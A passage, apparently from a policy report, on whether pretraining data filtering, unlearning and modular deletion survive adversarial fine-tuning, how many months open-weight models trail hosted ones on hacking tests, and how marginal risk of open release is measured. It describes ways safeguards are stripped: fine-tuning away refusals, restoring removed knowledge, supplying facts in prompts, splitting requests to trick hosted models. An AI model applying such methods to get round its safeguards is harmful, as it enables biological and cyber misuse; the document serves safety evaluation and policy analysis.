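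The comparison probably still makes filtering look a little better than it is. The lower figure comes from outsiders trying to break other people's defences, while the higher one comes from the team that built the filter. O'Brien and colleagues say that a different attack could well get more out of their models.

They also question whether 10,000 steps is enough, conceding that it isn't very much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run several thousand for little extra money. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding the right text to train on. The collections and test questions they borrowed for their experiments had cost more than $200,000 to make, and were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. A collection that taught dangerous methods would presumably be harder to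 assemble, though nobody has established how good it would have to be. Casper and colleagues are also unsure whether the shortage of data is much of a barrier.

Premise 4 holds almost without qualification for refusals and unlearning. For filtering, it depends on the resources of whoever wants the missing knowledge back. That person needs suitable text and probably some expertise in the subject, which would stop many of the people who can download a derivative. It would not stop a well-funded group, which could then publish the result for everyone else.

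### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A simpler way around a model's ignorance is to give it the information. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, which a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Filtering had removed facts about hazardous biology, but the models could still read a passage and use it.

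Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when it was given the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, none of the defences held, alone or in combination.

This gap is serious because people increasingly connect models to search tools that fetch documents for them, though it is less clear how much this helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that if a model can find a dangerous document by searching, the user could have found it without the model, so the model may not add much. Casper and colleagues observed that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and suspected that the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models. If so, a model that knows no virology would also be bad at searching the virology literature, and filtering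 would still have some value.

### Whether filtering holds up in larger models

The 2026 evidence on scale is encouraging but limited. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole medical documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside documents. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/30 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest models trained with whole documents removed, and less than 1/7,000 to match those trained with only words and phrases removed. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. They could also still learn to refuse medical requests, which some researchers had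 feared would be impossible for a model that didn't know the subject.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion weights needed 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. At 113 million weights, it needed only three times as many as with filtering alone, so this defence also seems to work better in larger models. It somewhat reduced the model's performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had little effect on other subjects.

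Their result for filtering alone was about 100,000 tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and filter, but most of the gap probably comes from their different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it has learned enough medicine to answer questions about it. Even so, the gap is a reason not to quote any single number of tokens as the strength of filtering.

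These models are all much smaller than the ones that worry regulators, and the evidence from a large released model is less favourable. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss for harm as a pre-release test and found that filtering was ineffective. Developers seldom publish what they filtered or how much, so it is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the method or in how OpenAI applied it.

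### Capabilities that the developer keeps back

Filtering deprives everyone, including people who develop vaccines, of the hazardous knowledge. A developer could train one model with the hazardous material for approved users and another without it for the public, but would have to pay for pretraining twice. Some researchers have therefore tried to collect the hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete from the public copy. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a 2025 study of this approach, found that the removal resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike traditional unlearning, though the method made training somewhat less efficient.

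Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model small extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on a virology paper always updated the virology module, but updated the shared part of the model only some of the time. Once a module was deleted, the model performed much like one that had never seen the subject, so a single training run could replace five separately filtered ones. In models of up to 5 billion weights, the deleted subjects were about as hard to restore as subjects filtered out of the training data.

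Those tests used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and the researchers expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the ability. The researchers also measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed practical tasks. Developers can't label every hazardous document correctly, but the method handled missing labels better than filtering did. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the modules kept out far more of the unwanted subjects than the filter did.

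These methods require training a new model. Jin and colleagues wanted a method that works on existing models. They chose three models whose networks contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They added new experts, trained the router to send hazardous text there, deleted the new experts, and then used a small amount of unlearning to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained. This lowered Qwen3.5's hazardous-biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by about five points, mostly because it did worse on biology and health questions.

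Their headline result is that the biology score rose only to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. But in that experiment they fine-tuned the full model before deleting the experts, which only the developer can do. The public has only the released model. When the researchers fine-tuned that model directly on the same data, its score rose to 63.0%, and the other two models ended at 64.6% and 55.7%. This is better than unlearning alone, but Qwen3.5 still regained more than half of what it had lost, even though the fine-tuning was not meant to restore it. The main experiments did not include a deliberate attack.

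### Virology and hacking

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering has produced durable results when developers removed whole fields of science or engineering, but not for niche topics within a field or for general tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to help with crime. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Virology is a small part of what a model knows, but it suits filtering because it is a fairly self-contained body of facts, which a developer can remove along with a wide margin of related material.

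The explanation O'Brien and colleagues suggest is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that hasn't read them has little to go on. It can't work out from general reasoning ability how a particular virus behaved in a particular experiment. A model's tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge in this way, and good values of its own would presumably count as tendencies.

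Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since shown that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so the filter may still have helped.

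Finding a flaw in the clinic's booking software takes a different kind of ability. The model has to read the code, notice that the program accepts input its author did not expect, and produce that input. A programmer who repairs the software does much the same, often producing the input too, to check that the repair works. If a developer filtered hacking manuals out of the training data, the model would know fewer established tricks, but a model that is good at debugging could probably work out many of them. To prevent that, the developer would have to filter out programming itself, which is one of the main reasons people use these models. Facts supplied in the prompt are also a bigger problem here, because the code under attack contains much of what the attacker needs to know.

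This is partly an inference, since Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. The experiments so far have tested an easier case. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the shared part of the network. Jin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5's score on a cybersecurity test from 57.6% to 28.2%, and ordinary fine-tuning of the released model raised it only to 35.9%, which looks more durable than their result for biology. But the test is multiple-choice, and a model that fails it may still be able to find a bug. One of their three models, Gemma 4, also showed a hint of entanglement, since removing its cybersecurity knowledge lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, and most of that loss disappeared only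 after further training. The other two models lost about three points each.

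## How soon frontier capabilities reach open weights

Filtering probably can't keep hacking ability out of a model that programs well, so a developer who publishes such a model publishes the ability too. New capabilities have generally appeared in hosted models first. The capability lag is the time between when a capability appears in the best hosted models and when it appears in open-weight models. During that time, the controls on hosted models still restrict who can use the capability, and defenders can fix some of the weaknesses it could be used to exploit.

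### Matching an open model to an earlier hosted one

Researchers measure the lag by testing an open model, finding the earliest hosted model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used this method with a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first hosted model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026.

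Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for the same model, counting to 3 December instead of the release date. The lag at release is the time a capability took to become public. The current lag is the age of the best open model's abilities, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better model. Someone preparing a defence needs the lag at release, because they have only until the weights appear.

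The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Its score on a general index matched that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off in June on the US government's orders. The government was worried about hacking, which a general index measures poorly. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

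### Government tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight normally call for a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

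GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two hosted models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at roughly the same point as Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of just under seven months. Together, the two tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

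AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few network simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them, though a criminal with a particular target might well do so.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could have run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek has since raised its output prices, between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold on 16 August. Even if the whole cost had risen 4.6-fold, a run would cost about $5.50.

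### Kimi K3 and the full exploit

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

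The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it completes. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run code of their choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it did not achieve code execution on any task. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

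Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, which the averages don't show. Four hosted models had already done this, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker can easily repeat an attempt, so a success rate of one in ten may be enough. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while on a real network nine failures might well get the attacker noticed.

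The comparison also measures what each model can do, not what a member of the public could get from it, because the institutes tested the US models with their filters switched off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

These results look quite different from the ones in Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts 12 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5. A month earlier, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued that open-weight models had already closed the gap with the frontier, but that was premature for building complete exploits.

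### GLM-5.3 and the autumn estimates

On 14 August, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's.

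*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits on its own. According to the analysis, the first model able to do this was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. Anthropic sells competing models, but other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

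AISI cautioned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated most of that jump by the end of the summer.

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Most of the apparent new increase since July comes from the end date Epoch used. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. On Epoch's index of hacking tests, GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview in April. Epoch counted back from October to March and April. If Z.ai published the weights on schedule at the end of August, the lag at release was between four and five months, which is within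 AISI's range. Some of the scores also rest on only a few tests.

### Why the estimates differ

Even a single evaluator can find different lags for the same model, depending on the ability measured. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag | Counted up to |
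|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months | release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | just under 7 months | release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | 6 months | release |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index | 64 days | release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
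| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | general index | 175 days | release |

The measured lag also depends on the choice of index. Willison noted that on another Artificial Analysis index Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On that index the match would be with Opus 5.5, which would change the lag. Researchers also have to change their tests over time, because once both models get nearly everything right, the scores no longer show a real difference between them. In a comparison of open and hosted models since 2022, the research firm SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for each era because the simple questions that separated models in 2023 are now far too easy.

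The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but seven months on a test of visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture. Developers choose what to train their models on, and progress is probably quickest where a computer can check the answers. A computer can check whether a program crashes a browser, so a company can train a model on thousands of attempts without paying anyone to mark them, but there is no equally convenient way to check laboratory work with viruses.

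A four-month lag in hacking is not evidence of a four-month lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing inferences like this from its results. The developer of an open model might also have filtered virology out of the training data, which could leave the model close to the frontier in programming but far behind in virology.

Measurements for biology are scarce. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. This is a reason not to assume that open models are safely behind in biology, but it covers only one model, and being good at biology tasks is some way from being able to help a novice make a weapon.

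### How much time defenders have

AISI calls the lag a preparation time. Suppose the lag is L months and defenders need D months to protect themselves against a new capability, starting when it first appears in a hosted model. They are then exposed for D minus L months, or not at all if L is at least D.

Take the clinic's booking software again. Say its makers need nine months to find the flaws that the new models can find, repair them and get every clinic to install the repairs. The nine months are invented, but the effect of the lag is easy to see:

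- With a lag of 4 months, the clinics are exposed for 5 months.
- With a lag of 7 months, they are exposed for 2 months.
- With a lag of 10 months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, they are not exposed at all.

The sum assumes that defenders can use the hosted model from the first day, which was true of Anthropic's chosen partners for Mythos Preview but not of the average clinic. It also assumes that attackers have to wait for open weights, but some will get past the safeguards on a hosted model. Finally, it covers only one generation of models. If D stays at nine months and L at five for each new generation, software makers eventually repair every flaw but always stay four months behind the newest open model.

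A lag in months can also be converted into a rough gap in ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a lag of L months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/3.6), or about 2.2 for 4 months and 3.9 for 7. If the best hosted model had a 12-hour horizon, the best open one would have a horizon of roughly 3 to 5.5 hours.

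This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a lag from AISI's hacking tests with a doubling time from METR's tasks, which are mostly ordinary software work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using data up to mid-2025, found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months at the slowest. With that doubling time, the same lags would give factors of only 1.4 to 1.8. Mozilla made a similar calculation from older METR data, with a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for hosted models, and got a factor of 1.74.

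When the frontier moves faster, open models can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. That doesn't help the clinics much, because what an attacker can do to them depends on the open model's own ability, and they still have the same number of months before a new frontier capability reaches open models.

### Copying from hosted models

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, can shorten the lag because the following company doesn't have to rediscover everything the leader learned. But that company can't start until it can send questions to the leader's model, and the leader can look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of requests and close them.

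Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted partners, so Z.ai had no obvious way to copy from it on a large scale. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to it within about five months, though Z.ai could have learned from other hosted models in the meantime. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay on Moonshot's model, attributes that model's strength to scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, with far fewer resources than the American leaders had. If that is right, ending distillation completely would lengthen the lag by an uncertain number of months, but Chinese companies could still follow.

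### Chips

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting chips in other countries, which doesn't require importing them.

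A US rule aimed at this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

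Longer intervals between releases would let open models fall further behind, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as the last. An open model that starts two months behind is eight months behind just before its successor arrives if releases come every six months, and 14 months behind if they come every year. It is too early to see any such effect, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule began.

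The rule would also not affect American open-weight models. Unless Amazon changes its policy, Ergo limits what the rule can achieve. On Raschka's figures, the lag on 3 December would have been at most 177 days even if no Chinese company had published anything.

### Developers that keep their best weights

The same figures show roughly how much the lag depends on one company's decision. If Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December would have been between 93 and 177 days behind, so publishing them shortened the lag by up to three months. Z.ai's delay in publishing added two weeks. Such short delays help only if defenders use them, but if a leading open developer stopped publishing altogether, the lag could grow considerably until a rival caught up.

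Developers of hosted models can lengthen the preparation time by giving defenders a model before the public gets it. Fasano and colleagues say that the partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Raschka points out that companies' private models may have reached the scores he uses before their public models did. If so, the true lag is longer than his figures, but the extra months help a clinic only if someone is using the private model to find and fix flaws in the clinic's software.

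### From published weights to a home computer

An open-weight capability first reaches people who can run a very large model, and later reaches people with ordinary hardware. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is far too large for any laptop. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that runs on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip was 23 points below.

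In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

How long the clinic has to prepare therefore depends on whom it fears. Organised criminals can rent a server, so the clinic's time to prepare for them ends when the weights are released. A lone offender with a gaming computer may have to wait up to a year after the hosted model's release, unless a hosting company with no filters runs the large model for him sooner.

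## Measuring the risk that an open release adds

Openly releasing the weights of a model with a dangerous capability doesn't necessarily increase harm. People who want to cause harm may already have other tools that work as well, and some of their plans fail for reasons that a better model can't fix. The case for or against a release therefore depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already pose.

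### Six steps

The usual method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Some of the paper's 25 authors are from organisations with a stake in open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The method has six steps, and one of the paper's worked examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Lone hackers, small groups and governments all look for software flaws, but with very different means.
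2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, some of them free.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a criminal had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws.
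5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with any added risk. Language models had already improved one popular flaw-finding tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

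Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps led them to a different conclusion for non-consensual sexual images. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill could then use the fine-tuned model. Incidents had already harmed people, so they judged the marginal risk considerable.

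The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. By autumn 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, so anyone repeating the analysis would have to redo the fourth step and check the assumptions in the sixth.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

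### Why it became the standard reply

A common argument for restricting open models was that they could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. The marginal-risk reply is that a search engine can too. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack, although the models of that time were far weaker than today's. So defenders of open release could accept that criminals use open models and still ask critics to show that the models made a difference.

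It helped that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) announced the paper a week after a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had asked the public more than 50 questions about open models. Later that year, the NTIA concluded in a report that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. But the NTIA recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they improved. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that policymakers should judge openness by its marginal risk.

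The framework is neutral in principle, as the example of sexual images shows, but in practice it favours release when evidence is scarce, because it puts the burden of proof on critics. A lack of evidence that a model adds risk is a weaker reason to release it than evidence that it adds little. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

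### Testing what an attacker could make of the weights

The fourth step calls for evidence. Developers of open models used to typically report how often the model refused unsafe requests, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such figures describe the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will use a modified copy. In worst-case testing, the developer privately tries to make the model as dangerous as possible, then compares the result with what people can already get elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats some analysis of malicious fine-tuning as necessary for assessing the worst case.

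Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b before the company published the model's weights in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They tested two domains, biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and further training was unlikely to change that.

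OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without reducing general ability. It then trained one copy further for biology and another for hacking. The comparison included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and one hosted model, OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

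The tests were meant to show whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the capability level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They were also meant to show whether the release would add to the dangerous capabilities already available to the public through existing open models.

### What the gpt-oss tests found

In biology, Wallace and colleagues found that the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for a slightly later version of the model, and there o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge as well, so the one-point lead means very little.

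The comparison with human experts is more informative.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | The modified gpt-oss passed it. |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 40% on average | All models passed it. |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models passed 63%. None passed 80%. |
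| Finding errors in published lab procedures, short answers | 42% for the median expert | No model reached it. |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures, short answers | 36.4% for a strong individual | No model reached it. |

The models did well at recalling information and choosing between answers, but badly at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. OpenAI's researchers had added training material aimed at this weakness, but the modified model still fell short.

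The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, but usually by a small margin. When gpt-oss ran without modification or web browsing, an existing open model performed at or near its level on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

Extra training made little difference to hacking performance. The modified model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level security puzzles, and no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals did not help because the unmodified gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests.

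OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that this contributed to the decision to publish. Outside experts, among them METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, had reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

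The argument that gpt-oss was below the High threshold is fairly strong for its time, because the testing assumed an attacker much better equipped than a novice. The threshold concerns novices, but testing for such an attacker is right because novices can download derivatives that experts have made.

### How few developers run such tests

Most developers of open models do much less. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches for evaluating the particular risks of open weights. It checks 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against these standards. One family met all four, and most met none.

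Even OpenAI, which consulted outsiders, decided for itself which of their recommendations to adopt and whether to publish the model. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, describes a wider problem in which developers compare capabilities on public rankings updated within hours but measure safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results.

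In 2026 outsiders did some of the testing instead of developers, including the government tests of Kimi K3 and SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2. These tests help compare models, but a developer that wants to know the worst case also has to test what further training could add. This takes money and specialist data. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers should first specify the attacker's skills, budget and available time. Otherwise, two developers' results for the same danger may not be comparable.

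### Added to what?

A model's marginal risk also depends on what else is available when the comparison is made. When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, the main open-weight model it used for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528. On SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss during the study, although gpt-oss itself was no less capable.

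If two equally dangerous models come out a week apart, the first developer is responsible for all of the added risk and the second for none. This gives each developer an odd incentive to wait for someone else to publish first.

There is still a good case for comparing each release with the latest alternatives, because a developer controls only its own release and the comparison shows what its decision would change. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another does little to stop criminals, who can download the first, while people who would have used the withheld model for research or medicine lose some benefit.

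The argument holds only if the models are equal in practice as well as in their scores. Wallace and colleagues say their tests might miss differences in how easily models can be fine-tuned and how often they make false statements. Size is another such difference. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single specialised chip, which could make it more useful to a small group than a much larger model with the same scores.

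This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer in a long series uses it. Suppose each release adds 10% to the total risk at the time. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the total risk is about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases (1.1^10) and about 6.7 times after 20. Even if each release added only 10% of the original risk, with no compounding, ten releases would double it.

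Measurement error can hide the increase altogether. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the margin of error is five points. No developer would find a clear difference from the previous model, but after ten releases the score would have risen by 30 points. This worry is realistic because some margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several points wide.

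These sums are only illustrations, because nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack precisely enough to say that a model raised it by 10%. Better defences may also reduce the total risk while models improve. But the sums show why Bengio and colleagues warn about successive releases. Wallace and colleagues say that developers should also consider absolute risk, because otherwise a series of open models could reach high or critical levels of risk without any clear jump.

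A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any capable open-weight model existed, would show the accumulated increase in risk. It also fits the governance assumption better, because police, hospitals and software makers have to cope with the total amount of misuse. But nobody can observe today's world without open models, so researchers would have to estimate the risk in that world and agree on the estimate. A fixed baseline could also lead a regulator to blame the latest developer for risk that others had created.

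The better baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer whose model is no more dangerous than several already published can reasonably consider only the risk that its own release adds. A government should consider the total risk from the whole series of releases, because it can set rules for all developers. The developer of the most capable open model has the weakest case for considering only the added risk, since nobody has published an equally capable model. A fixed capability threshold like OpenAI's High is one way to limit the total risk, provided that developers do not raise it each time a model gets close.

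### The comparison with hosted models

A hosted model is a difficult baseline for a different reason. OpenAI used o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This is a sensible way to compare capabilities, but it leaves out the filters and account bans that a real user of o3 faced and a user of gpt-oss could avoid. An open model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore still add risk.

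The comparison with o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss was below High, because o3 was below High. It does not show that the release added nothing to what hosted models already offered. Casper and colleagues regard the added risk of open models over hosted ones as unsettled.

An article in Tech Policy Press points out that people can strip the safeguards from hosted models as well as open ones, through fine-tuning or distillation. The article is responding to the related objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a version without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. This is a reason to test modified versions of both open and hosted models. It also narrows the difference between them, though a hosting company can stop offering fine-tuning to a customer who abuses it.

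### Tools that arrive after the test

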